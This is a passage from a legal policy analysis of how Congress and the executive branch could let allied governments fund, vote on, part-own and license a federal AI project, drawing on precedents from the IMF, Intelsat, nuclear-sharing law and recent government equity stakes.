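The laws governing the Defense Department come much closer to what the allies want. All five would qualify as partners, since Britain, Germany and the Netherlands belong to NATO and the United States treats Japan and Australia as major non-NATO allies. Such arrangements can be very large. In the F-35 programme, Belfield's model for sharing AI, the eight original partner countries agreed to put more than $4 billion into developing the aircraft.

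Section 2350i directly addresses the Miscellaneous Receipts Act by letting the Defense Department put an ally's contribution in an American account and use it to pay contractors and overheads, or to refund the partners. Section 27 also eases the problem with the Antideficiency Act, because the United States can sign a contract on behalf of its partners without an appropriation for their share, provided they agree to pay on time and cover their part of any damages or cancellation costs.

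But the project belongs to the Energy Department, and much of its work isn't military. As with the export rules, the targeting model would probably qualify and the battery model would not. The hardest case is a general-purpose model, which might improve conventional defence along with nearly everything else. The government could argue that military usefulness is enough, but by that reasoning it could also use these laws for joint research on weather forecasting or medicine. The word "conventional" also excludes nuclear weapons work.

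Under section 2350a, the American money for a joint research project also may not be spent on equipment or services from a foreign government or company. This would be awkward for a project with data centres abroad, because the Pentagon couldn't use that money to rent computers from a British firm, although Britain could pay for them as part of its own share.

One practical option is to divide the project. The Defense Department could develop military models with the allies under its own statutes, while the Energy Department worked with them on civilian models and each country paid its own costs. Federal law requires agencies to spend each appropriation only on its intended purpose, so the departments would have to keep separate accounts. This would be hard if both kinds of model started from the same expensive training run. The Energy Department would need a new law to share a single civilian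 budget with the allies.

### When Congress forbids the spending

Congress can also use a spending bill to stop the executive branch from working with another government. The best-known example is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress enacted in April 2011. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally "in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically allowed it. It also barred NASA from using the money to host official Chinese visitors.

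John Holdren, OSTP's director and the President's science adviser, met Chinese officials in Washington a few weeks later. According to GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011), he opened a dialogue on innovation policy with China's science minister, hosted a dinner for Chinese dignitaries, and spoke at a two-day economic conference. The week's events cost OSTP about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

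In *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) sided with Holdren. It reasoned that the President alone decides when the United States negotiates, what about and through whom, so Congress could not stop him from sending his science adviser. OLC concluded that Congress could not avoid this limit by writing the ban as a spending restriction, as it had also concluded about UN command of American troops. It said the President's power also covered the work that makes diplomacy possible, such as briefing papers, travel, translation, meals and small gifts.

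The Justice Department considered only part of the ban invalid. Congress may restrict how the executive carries out agreements it has already negotiated, as long as the restriction does not interfere with diplomacy. In the opinion's example, OSTP had agreed with China on American energy-efficiency targets. Congress could refuse to pay for OSTP to join a conference where American businesses worked out how to meet those targets. But it could not stop officials from studying how well an agreement was working to prepare for the next talks.

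Three weeks later GAO reached the opposite conclusion about the same meetings. OSTP did not deny that the ban covered them, and GAO said it was not its job to decide whether a statute was constitutional. It would apply the law as written unless a court struck it down, and no court had considered the ban. GAO also concluded that OSTP had broken the Antideficiency Act, because Congress had provided no money for the meetings.

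At a House hearing that November, Wolf said that "following the law is not voluntary for administration officials" and wanted Holdren to admit his error publicly, while Holdren relied on the OLC opinion, SpaceNews reported. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* described the threat, and Congress cut OSTP's budget by about a third for fiscal year 2012. The OLC opinion could not protect the office from this cut, because its argument assumed that Congress had otherwise provided the money.

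Congress has kept the ban since then, though later versions let NASA work with China if it first certifies to Congress that the activity poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The Washington Examiner's June 2026 editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* called for strict enforcement.

#### A similar ban on the AI project

The science adviser, who heads OSTP, now provides general leadership for the Genesis Mission, so a ban of this kind could easily apply to a federal AI programme. A hypothetical ban might forbid the Energy Department to use its money "to share control of any AI project with a foreign government".

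Under OLC's reasoning, the Secretary could still tell allied ministers about the next training run and listen to their objections, because that is diplomacy. Congress could stop the department from paying for a board with allied members or sending them model weights, because those actions would carry out an agreement. Inspection is harder to classify. OLC allowed OSTP staff to support an expert group that monitored whether both countries were keeping their commitments, to the extent that the work informed later talks. But an escorted tour of a data centre looks more like carrying out an existing promise.

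A spending ban might work badly against an allied veto, because leaving a model unreleased costs almost nothing. GAO would presumably still count the staff time spent asking the allies, as it did with the $3,500. Congress would do better to forbid the veto directly.

Congress has a stronger case than the President for controlling anything beyond talks. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court held that only the President can recognise foreign governments, but it declined to accept his broader claim to exclusive control of diplomatic relations. The 2011 opinion relies heavily on the executive branch's earlier statements about its own powers, which a court might give less weight. An ally should therefore assume that a future Congress could stop most of the project's practical sharing with a single clause in a spending bill.

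### Can an ally count on money already voted?

Even when Congress has voted the American share, the President may try not to spend it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets him withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers his request to cancel the appropriation. If Congress does not agree in that time, he must release the money.

The Trump administration has twice made such a request so late that the money would expire before the 45 days ended, a tactic called a pocket rescission. On 28 August 2025 the President proposed to cancel nearly $5 billion in foreign aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* reports that all 15 accounts expired at the end of September, while Congress had until 23 October to consider the request.

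The Congressional Research Service describes two readings of the Act. The White House budget office argues that the Act lets the President withhold money for 45 days and does not expressly forbid a request to cancel it near the end of the fiscal year. GAO responds that the Act requires him to release the money if Congress does not cancel it, which he cannot do once the money has expired. GAO's reading seems better, because under the budget office's reading a President could cancel any expiring appropriation by waiting until late summer to make the request.

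The courts have not settled the question. Humanitarian groups sued in 2025, and a lower court blocked the withholding, but the Supreme Court let it continue while the case went on. *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026) explains that the justices thought the groups probably could not sue and did not decide whether the tactic was legal. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that the President's authority over foreign affairs was also a major factor in the decision.

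The President repeated the tactic on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, withholding more than $800 million from 11 accounts, this time for domestic programmes. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports that the programmes included health and education. GAO again found the withholding unlawful. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a critical account from October, says that a challenge is before the courts and no court has upheld a pocket rescission on the merits.

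For the example project, the 2025 order is the more worrying precedent. The American share would mostly go to laboratories in the United States, but the government could describe it as part of an agreement with five foreign governments. A judge might then hesitate to order the President to spend it, and neither the allies nor a laboratory could be confident of being allowed to sue. The 1974 Act lets the head of GAO sue, but that has happened only once, in 1975, and the case ended without a ruling on the President's powers.

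The type of appropriation could protect the allies more than a lawsuit would. Congress usually lets the Energy Department's science money remain available until the department spends it. A pocket rescission depends on an expiry date, so it shouldn't work against money without one. The President could still delay the project for 45 days, but the Act bars him from proposing to cancel the same money again after he has released it. If Congress funded the project through one-year appropriations, the allies would be exposed to a pocket rescission every September.

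The allies can also reduce the risk by timing their own payments. Once the department has committed money in a signed contract, backing out usually means paying compensation, so a President gains less by stopping the work. Japan could pay its $500 million in yearly instalments, each due only after the American share for that year was under contract.

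## Can an ally own part of the project?

Japan could pay for half of the example project and still own none of it, because the project is a programme inside the Energy Department and has no shares to sell. The buildings, chips and files that the department pays for belong to the United States, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property. The department therefore needs a statute before it can sell or give any of that property to an ally. The general property laws mostly let agencies dispose of things they no longer need, and a new AI model would not normally be one of them.

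It is also unclear what owning part of the weights would mean. US copyright does not cover works that federal employees create as part of their jobs, and it may not cover numbers produced by a training run. In practice, the owner of a model is whoever has a copy and can keep others from getting one. An agreement that gave Japan 10% of the weights would mean little unless it also specified whether Japan could hold a copy, run it, or license it to others.

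Hardware is easier to divide, because an ally can keep ownership of chips it lends. The International Space Station works similarly. Under a 1998 agreement, each partner owns the parts it supplied, and the partners share the station's use. Outside the Russian section, the United States gets 76.6% of the use, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. The United States joined through an executive agreement, although Congress still had to fund the American parts. An AI project organized this way would give each ally something definite to own, but the chips would soon go out of date.

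### Forming a company to hold the project

The department could try to create shares by putting the project into a company. But the U.S. Code's *Establishing and acquiring corporations* (31 U.S.C. 9102) allows an agency to establish or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. This rule comes from the *Government Corporation Control Act* (1945), which Congress passed after finding that agencies had been forming companies under state law and spending federal money through them.

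The executive branch has recently read the Act strictly. The CHIPS Act required the Commerce Department to establish a national centre for semiconductor research, and in 2023 the department decided that an independent non-profit should run it. The department picked a committee, the committee picked trustees, and the trustees incorporated a company called Natcast in Delaware. They worked from a 249-page guidebook that the department had paid for, complete with ready-made bylaws. In January 2025 the department agreed to give Natcast up to $7.4 billion.

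The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) concluded that the Commerce Department had broken the law by creating Natcast. Congress had authorised a research centre but had not specifically authorised a corporation. Commerce's general power to enter into "other transactions" was not enough, because OLC considered it "the antithesis of a specific authorization". The same legislation expressly told the Secretary of Energy to set up a non-profit foundation, which showed that Congress knew how to authorise one. It made no difference that private people had signed Natcast's incorporation papers, or that Natcast was free to make most of its own decisions afterwards.

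The opinion was convenient for an administration that wanted to cancel Natcast's funding, and OLC had to withdraw its earlier informal advice to reach it. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell 2025) mentions a court decision that seems more lenient, because it suggested using the *Lebron* test to decide which companies the Act covers. But OLC's view would bind the Energy Department. The department could not form a company for the project and sell shares to the allies, and it probably could not get the Dutch government to form one to its design either.

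The allies might form a company on their own. In 2000 OLC allowed NASA to share in the earnings of a company that private investors had created without NASA's help and that had its own business in high-definition television images. An allied company that bought chips and rented them to the department would look fairly similar. If the company actually ran the project, however, the department would face a problem that OLC noticed with Natcast. If the department kept a lot of control over the company, it could violate the 1945 Act, and if it kept too little, it could violate the nondelegation rule.

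#### What a charter would say about foreign shareholders

Congress can avoid all this by chartering the company itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* explains that there is no general federal law for setting up companies, so each government corporation has its own Act. The Act for this one would have to specify whether foreign governments may own shares, how much they may own in total, and whether their shares carry votes. It would also need a rule on resale, because otherwise Japan, for example, could sell its shares to an investment fund that the US government would not have approved.

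Congress faced the same choices with the early national banks. Under the 1791 charter of the First Bank, only shareholders living in the United States could vote by proxy, so shareholders abroad had in practice no vote. By 1811 foreigners owned about 18,000 of the bank's 25,000 shares. Opponents used this against the bank when its charter came up for renewal, even though the foreigners had almost no say in running it, and Congress let the charter lapse. Non-voting shares in the AI project would raise no problem under the Appointments Clause, because the allies holding them would elect no directors, but they might not protect the project from similar political opposition.

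### Buying into a laboratory

The private laboratories that work for the department do have shares, and an ally can buy them without an Act of Congress. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes basing a system of international control on such purchases. One or more companies would develop AGI, and foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some classes of share could carry many more votes than others. The US government would keep its power to regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom argues that property rights are older and sturdier than any institution someone might invent for AGI, and that powerful shareholders would have reasons to defend those rights.

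If the department owns the weights, an ally that buys a share in a laboratory gets part of the laboratory's profits but no part of the example project. The purchase would also be subject to three sets of rules, which start to apply at different points.

| Rule | Where it starts | Which of the five allies get easier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment review of takeovers | Control, with no fixed percentage. A purely passive stake of 10% or less is exempt | None |
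| Foreign investment review of smaller stakes in sensitive companies | Any size, if the stake brings a board or observer seat, non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology or data | Britain and Australia |
| Compulsory notice before buying into a sensitive company | 25% of the votes, if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the buyer | Britain and Australia |
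| Ownership rules for contractors with security clearances | Reporting starts at 5% of any class of shares. Restrictions depend on influence | Britain and Australia, for the most secret categories |
| 10 U.S.C. 4874 | Effective ownership or control, as the Secretary of Energy or Defense judges it | None for AI work |

#### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. CFIUS can negotiate conditions with the buyer, and the President can block a purchase or undo one that has already been completed.

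The rules are stricter for companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A laboratory that builds targeting models would qualify, because items on the Munitions List count as critical technology. It is less clear whether a laboratory with only general-purpose models would qualify, now that Commerce has taken model weights off its control list. The personal data the laboratory holds might be enough.

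When a foreign government would gain control of an American business, the Committee must normally conduct a full investigation unless senior officials find that the deal poses no threat. Governments of "excepted foreign states" are exempt from review for some purchases that don't give them control. The Treasury put Australia, Canada and Britain on its list of excepted states in 2020 and added New Zealand in 2022. Britain could therefore buy 15% of a sensitive laboratory and take a board seat without review, as long as it did not gain control. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were not on the list, so the Committee could review the same purchase by any of them.

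None of this is much of an obstacle if the President wants the ally to invest, since the executive branch runs the whole process. The limits on what the laboratory may do afterwards are more important.

#### Secret work

A laboratory needs a security clearance to do classified work, and it can lose the clearance if foreign ownership, control or influence puts classified information at risk. The government usually manages that risk through an agreement. If an ally has a small stake and no right to a board seat, the laboratory's board can resolve to keep the ally away from classified material. An ally with a board seat needs a fuller security agreement. If the ally effectively controls the laboratory, the government may require a special security agreement, with American outsiders on the board, or require the ally to transfer its voting rights to cleared Americans, so an ally that buys more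 of the company can end up with less say over its classified work.

A foreign-owned company under a special security agreement traditionally needed an official finding that the national interest justified its access to the most sensitive information, such as top secret information and Restricted Data. Congress removed that requirement, effective October 2020, for companies with parents in a few close allies, including Britain and Australia. A laboratory with a German or Japanese parent would still need the finding.

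The strictest rule, *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* (10 U.S.C. 4874), bars the Defense Department from awarding a contract to a company that a foreign government controls if the work requires access to certain especially sensitive information. It also applies to Energy Department contracts under a national security programme. Congress enacted it in 1992, the year the French state-owned company Thomson-CSF tried to buy an American missile maker. The rule probably wouldn't affect the battery model, but it could easily cover the targeting model.

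The statutory test is whether a foreign government "effectively" owns or controls the company. The Secretary concerned decides this, and the statute sets no percentage. If each of the five allies bought 12% of a laboratory, they would together hold 60%, but no single government would control it. That might take the laboratory outside the ban, which refers to "a foreign government". However, under federal law the singular in a statute generally includes the plural, so the Secretary could treat five governments that voted together as one owner.

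The Secretary can also waive the ban if the contract is essential to national security. The U.S. Code requires 45 days' notice to Congress for waivers on environmental clean-up contracts, but not for national security waivers. The Secretary of Energy could therefore act alone to bring an allied-owned laboratory into the project. The waiver would not lift the separate limits on sharing Restricted Data.

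### Stakes that the government has taken without a new law

The Trump administration has been much less cautious about owning parts of companies than OLC was about creating one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts 29 deals since January 2025 in which the government took direct ownership, worth $26.5 billion, including two by the Energy Department. These deals show how broadly the executive will read an old statute, but in most of them the government was acquiring property, whereas it would have to give up property to make an ally part-owner of a federal project.

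#### Intel

On 22 August 2025, the chipmaker Intel agreed to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company. In return, the government would pay $8.9 billion, most of it in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had already won. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. The department can buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%.

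The administration did not publish a detailed legal basis for the Intel deal. Harrell thinks it probably relied on the CHIPS Act's language about financial assistance and "other transactions", which neither allows nor forbids taking shares. In 2022 two senators proposed making the Commerce Department take equity from companies that received grants, but the Senate did not adopt the idea. OLC first told Commerce that this kind of general language could not justify Natcast on 20 August 2025, two days before the Intel deal. The deal can be reconciled with that advice because the government, as a minority shareholder, hasn't acquired Intel, and Intel doesn't act as a federal agency.

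Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". The shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) summarises his claim that the board responded to threats by giving away $11 billion of stock for nothing meaningful. *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that include notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer told Intel not to think of the offer as a negotiation. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and got better terms. A federal judge in Delaware will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

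Congress could settle the question for future deals. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) describes a Republican bill that would write the practice of taking equity in private companies into law. A Senate bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) would go much further and make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund. If it passed and an ally then bought into one of those companies, the US government would already be the largest shareholder.

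#### US Steel

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government demanded a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over some decisions. Harrell says it reportedly gives the government a permanent say over moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investments and relocating jobs. The authority came from the foreign investment review law, section 721, which lets the Committee impose "any agreement or condition" to reduce a security risk. Earlier agreements of this kind were ordinary contracts, but the wording doesn't rule out a share. Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) argues that the security risk was a pretext, since Japan is a close ally, and that the share resulted from an abuse of presidential authority.

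An ally such as Japan might want its own golden share in a laboratory. The laboratory could issue one under ordinary company law, giving the ally a veto for almost no money. But the investment rules define control as power over important decisions, and a veto can be enough. The golden share could therefore count as foreign government control even if Japan owned no other stock, and the laboratory might then lose its most secret contracts unless the Secretary granted a waiver.

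#### The investment memorandum with Japan

The closest precedent for sharing profits with an ally is the US-Japan *Memorandum of Understanding* of 4 September 2025. Japan is to invest $550 billion in the United States by January 2029, in sectors that include AI. A committee chaired by the Commerce Secretary recommends investments and the President chooses among them. Japanese officials sit on a separate committee that the Americans should consult first. For each investment, the United States forms and manages an investment vehicle that pays out the profits.

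The two governments share the money equally until each has received a set amount, based on interest and gradual repayment of Japan's investment. After that, the United States gets 90% of the rest. Suppose Japan invests $10 billion in a data centre with an expected life of ten years, at an agreed interest rate of 5%. If the formula applies yearly, the set amount in the first year is $1.5 billion each: $500 million in interest and $1 billion for a tenth of the investment. If the data centre has $4 billion to distribute that year, Japan gets $1.6 billion and the United States gets $2.4 billion, before US taxes, although Japan provided all the investment.

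Japan may refuse to fund an investment, but it then gives up part of its later income and the President may raise tariffs on Japanese goods. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* points out that this gives Washington a lot of leverage. That leverage has been weaker since the tariff case. Before the memorandum existed, Axios' *U.S. trade agreement with Japan includes $550 billion in unanswered questions* (2025) asked what Japanese companies would gain without control or much of the profit.

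The administration could sign the memorandum without Congress because it creates no legally binding rights or obligations and either side can end it at any time. The investment vehicles are harder to justify. The United States agreed to create a series of them two days after OLC's opinion on Natcast. The government could argue that they are partnerships and not corporations, since the memorandum has the United States acting as a "general partner", or that they only hold investments and don't act as agencies. No court seems to have tested either argument.

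### Revenue, computing time and licences

An ally may not need equity if it can get the same benefits, such as a share of revenue, by contract. The Energy Department would need an Act of Congress to share its licence fees, but a laboratory can pay an ally from its own sales without one. The laboratory could, for example, agree to give Japan 5% of its revenue from a model for ten years in return for the use of Japanese chips. If Japan got no votes, board seat or technical secrets, foreign investment review would probably not apply.

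Guaranteeing an ally computing time is simplest when the ally supplies the computers. If Japan lends the project a fifth of its chips, the agreement can reserve a fifth of the computing time for Japanese work, as with the space station. The department already lets foreign researchers compete for time on its supercomputers. Promising a fixed share for ten years, whatever the merit of the work, goes well beyond that. For a large share, the department should get an Act of Congress. An ally can also buy time from a private data centre, though in an emergency the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own jobs first.

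Licences need the least new law. When a contractor makes an invention with federal money, 35 U.S.C. 202 already lets the agency reserve additional patent rights, including foreign ones, to meet American obligations under an international agreement. The department could use this power for a chip design or training technique that came out of the project. Model weights are mostly not patentable, so the contract with the laboratory would have to let the department license them to the allies. The department could probably license an unclassified civilian model under existing law if it had that clause and export clearance, and if it charged nothing or sent the fees to the Treasury.

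The ally should also ask where the licensed model will run. A right to use a model on American servers can be useless while Washington blocks access, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models found in June 2026. An ally with its own copy of those models could have kept using them.

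## What would an authorising law have to contain?

An agreement that gives the allies binding votes, a common budget and shared property needs an Act of Congress, but the drafters could borrow much of the text from existing laws. Congress has authorised US membership of banks where other countries hold most of the votes, participation in a satellite network with shared ownership, and an exchange of nuclear weapon designs with Britain. None of those laws gave foreign governments power over a federal department's own programme, so a law for the example project would also need some new clauses.

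### Votes at the World Bank and the IMF

The Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945 brought the United States into the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. Members' votes depend mainly on how much money they commit. The United States has 16.49% of the votes at the IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). It can block major decisions alone because they need 85% of the votes, but other members can outvote it on ordinary loans, which need only a majority.

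Under the Bretton Woods Agreements Act (22 U.S.C. § 286a), the President appoints one American governor for both the IMF and the World Bank, and an executive director for each, all with the Senate's consent. Congress originally let a council chaired by the Treasury Secretary decide whether to give American consent when either institution needed it. A 1965 reorganisation moved the council's powers to the President, who then delegated the power to instruct the representatives to the Treasury Secretary. The American director at the IMF therefore votes on instructions from a cabinet member whom the President can dismiss, which satisfies both the Appointments Clause and *Trump v. Slaughter*.

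The appointment rules can leave posts without a confirmed appointee. In December 2025 the Senate had not yet confirmed a governor, the President had not nominated an executive director for the IMF, and Treasury staff were filling both posts. Votes in an AI project might be urgent, so the law should name a deputy who can act.

Under section 286c, nobody may consent on behalf of the United States to a change in its IMF quota, the financial commitment that largely determines its votes, unless Congress authorises it by law. The same rule covers buying more shares in the Bank, lending to either institution and accepting an amendment to their founding articles.

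This rule restricts Americans, not the IMF, and it works because the other members cannot reach the 85% threshold without the United States. In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a large increase in quotas, but by December 2025 Congress had not authorised the American part, so the whole reform could not take effect. An earlier reform, from 2010, waited five years for Congress. If the example project's charter let the five allies amend it by simple majority, they could adopt an amendment even while a copy of section 286c barred the United States from agreeing to it.

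Congress lets the executive branch make some IMF decisions without new legislation. The United States can approve a sale of IMF gold if the Treasury Secretary certifies to Congress that the sale is necessary for one of a few listed purposes. The Secretary only has to give Congress 60 days' notice before the United States can consent to the IMF borrowing dollars from private lenders. An AI law could similarly require legislation to admit a new member, certification to Congress to release a model's weights, and notice to Congress of a very large training run.

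Later laws repeat the formula, including one for the Inter-American Development Bank, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional authorization needed for certain actions*. The Code's *Specific actions requiring Congressional authorization*, on another international fund, also bars an American vote for any amendment that would "change the purpose or functions of the Fund". That wording would suit a project that might begin with chemistry and move into weapons.

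The 1945 Act also makes only some articles of the founding agreements part of American law. Section 286h in the U.S. Code gives "full force and effect" to a short list of articles, mostly about the institutions' legal immunities. The other articles bind the United States internationally but do not operate as statutes. This avoids much of the trouble in the methyl bromide case, where a court had to work out whether later decisions by a treaty's members had changed American law.

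### Comsat and Intelsat

Congress shared control of satellites through a company that the government did not own. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised the company, Comsat, to operate for profit and provided that it would "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". The President appointed three directors, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six.

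The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 allowed Comsat to own and run a satellite system "in conjunction with foreign governments or business entities", and required the President to ensure that foreigners could take part. The United States joined Intelsat in 1964 on that fairly limited authority. Governments signed one agreement on principles. A second agreement, on money and operations, could be signed by whichever body each government chose, and Comsat signed it for the United States. The members owned the satellites in undivided shares, in proportion to their contributions, while Comsat managed the system. The executive branch treated both agreements as executive agreements and did not send them to the Senate as treaties.

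Allied governments had votes in Intelsat but almost no influence inside Comsat, the US member. Every Comsat director and officer had to be an American citizen. Foreigners could hold at most 20% of the shares outside the communications companies' portion, which came to about a tenth of all shares if those companies bought the full half that Congress had reserved for them. A law for the example project could use the same two-level structure, with an American-run company or agency as the US member of a joint body in which the allies have votes.

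The United States at first held 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, but the members had agreed from the start to renegotiate. They signed new agreements in 1971, which took effect in February 1973. As Forethought explains, these capped the American share at 40%, however much of the system the United States used, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. Each country now had one vote in an assembly of governments, though members' shares still mattered on the board that ran the system.

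Congress did not have to approve that loss of control. The 1962 Act required the President to supervise Comsat's foreign relations and Comsat to notify the State Department of its negotiations, but it had no equivalent of section 286c. The United States could therefore go from a guaranteed majority to a minority under the same statute. If Congress wants to keep 52% of the votes in an AI project, it should put that figure in the law.

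Congress allowed separate satellites outside the joint system for "unique governmental needs", and the armed forces used their own. This is a useful precedent for keeping military models out of a shared project, although a military model and a shared one, unlike two satellites, might come from the same training run.

#### Were Comsat's founders federal officers?

The Act required the President to appoint incorporators, with the Senate's consent, to set up Comsat and serve as its first board. President Kennedy nominated them on 4 October 1962, according to Comsat's chronology, but the Senate ended its session without voting, so he gave them temporary appointments. In his *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation* (1962), Kennedy told them they were "not officers or employees of the United States". The Attorney General's formal opinion of 25 October 1962, the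 Justice Department's *Communications Satellite Corporation* (1963), appears to have taken the same view.

That conclusion is probably still right, but the label in the statute is no longer enough to support it. Congress used the same words about Amtrak in 1970, and in *Lebron* the Supreme Court held that they settled only matters within Congress's control, such as which ordinary statutes applied to the company. Comsat's permanent board would still count as private under the *Lebron* test, because the President chose only a fifth of it. The incorporators are a closer case because he chose them all, but their job ended once shareholders had elected a board.

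The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has since made the position of allied directors a little safer with *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), issued four days before President Biden left office. In it, OLC called its 1996 and 2007 opinions largely consistent and confirmed that the clause covers only positions that are part of the federal government for constitutional purposes. For someone outside the government, the limit comes from the nondelegation rule. OLC discussed state officials, private people and a financial oversight board in Puerto Rico, so extending its reasoning to a Japanese director is an inference, though a reasonable one.

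OLC also endorsed *Kerpen v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (2018), a Fourth Circuit decision that might support a law leasing the department's data centres, including their chips, to an international organisation. The federal government owns the two main airports serving Washington but leases them to an authority created by Virginia and the District of Columbia. The President appoints only three of its seventeen directors. Drivers who objected to their tolls funding a railway argued, among other things, that the directors' appointments were invalid. The court held that the authority was not a federal body, so the Appointments Clause had little relevance. A judge might well be more cautious about advanced AI than about airports, and the authority in *Kerpen* was created by a state and the District rather than by foreign governments.

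### How Congress reopened nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended nearly all nuclear sharing, even with Britain, which had worked on the bomb with the Americans under the wartime Quebec Agreement. Congress banned exchanges on the industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also put weapons information under criminal secrecy rules with no exception for allies.

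Congress reopened civilian cooperation and allowed some sharing for military planning in 1954, then allowed the exchange of weapon designs in 1958. Section 144 of the Act sets out what the government may share. Subsection (a) covers secret information on civilian subjects such as reactors. Subsection (b) covers what an ally needs to plan its defence, train its forces and judge an enemy's nuclear capabilities, and NATO members receive some information this way. Subsection (c) covers weapon design, but only if the ally has already made "substantial progress" in developing its own weapons and needs the information to improve them. Only Britain met this condition in 1958, though Congress did not name it.

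Section 123 sets out the procedure. For military cooperation it works roughly like this:

1. The two governments write an agreement that fixes its scope and duration. The ally guarantees that it will protect what it receives and not pass it on without permission.
2. The President decides in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not create an unreasonable risk to it.
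3. The agreement goes to Congress and waits there for 60 days of continuous session. Congress can stop it by passing a resolution of disapproval.

President Eisenhower signed the 1958 amendments on 2 July, and the United States and Britain signed their agreement the next day. Congress had shortened the waiting period to 30 days for that session, so the agreement took effect on 4 August. It allowed the exchange of weapon designs and the sale of a nuclear propulsion plant for a British submarine. A 1959 amendment added nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts. The agreement forbids transferring complete weapons, and it gives neither country a vote on how the other designs or uses its weapons.

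The 1958 agreement is a poor precedent for sharing control, though a strong one for sharing secrets. Congress could still use its method for the example project by setting conditions for receiving a copy of the weights, such as a record of protecting comparable secrets and a substantial contribution to the project, and letting the President make separate agreements with the governments that meet them. The waiting period now gives Congress less power to block an agreement than it did in 1958, when Congress could disapprove one by concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. After *INS v. Chadha*, Congress changed this to a joint resolution, which he can veto, so blocking an agreement he wants now usually takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

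### An outline for the example project

The law would be easiest to defend if Congress moved the civilian part of the project out of the Energy Department. An international body with its own legal personality would lease some of the department's data centres, hire the laboratories, and own the models it trained. The allies would then vote on the body's property rather than the department's. Military models would stay with the United States.

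| Clause | What Congress would enact | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to join | The President may accept membership on the terms of an agreement that Congress has read. The department may lease data centres to the body and give it civilian models | The President cannot commit federal property or joint funding alone. An express clause also deals with the major questions doctrine, the statute on limiting armaments and, very probably, the argument for a treaty |
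| Allied votes and vetoes | They apply only to the body's own models, under its charter. Military models and laboratories' private models are outside it | Nondelegation, and most of the conflict with the President's military command |
| The American vote | A director whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at will. The Secretary of Energy gives instructions, and a named deputy can act | The Appointments Clause and the rule in *Slaughter* |
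| Decisions that return to Congress | Without a new law, no American may vote to amend the charter, admit a member, add military work, cut the US voting share or raise the US contribution | Doubt about whether later decisions by the members can change American commitments |
| American funding | Several years of money, available until spent, and power to sign longer contracts up to a stated ceiling | The Antideficiency Act, and the expiry dates that make a pocket rescission possible |
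| Allied money | A Treasury fund may receive it despite 31 U.S.C. 3302. The department may spend it on the project, make refunds and pay agreed shares of revenue | The Miscellaneous Receipts Act and the need for an appropriation |
| Exports | Transfers to members for the project need no licence. Members may not pass weights on without American consent | Arms licensing, and doubt about whether the exemption for government programmes applies |
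| Secrets and inspection | Inspectors may see listed records, including contractors' trade secrets. Nuclear weapons information still goes through sections 123 and 144 | The Trade Secrets Act, and the 1998 and 2006 inspection laws' poor fit with AI |
| Staff | Americans may accept posts and pay from the body, and its committees are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act | The Foreign Emoluments Clause and the open-meeting rules |
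| Exit | A year's notice to the allies and to Congress, with rules for dividing money, chips and copies of the models | Uncertainty about what survives when the United States leaves |

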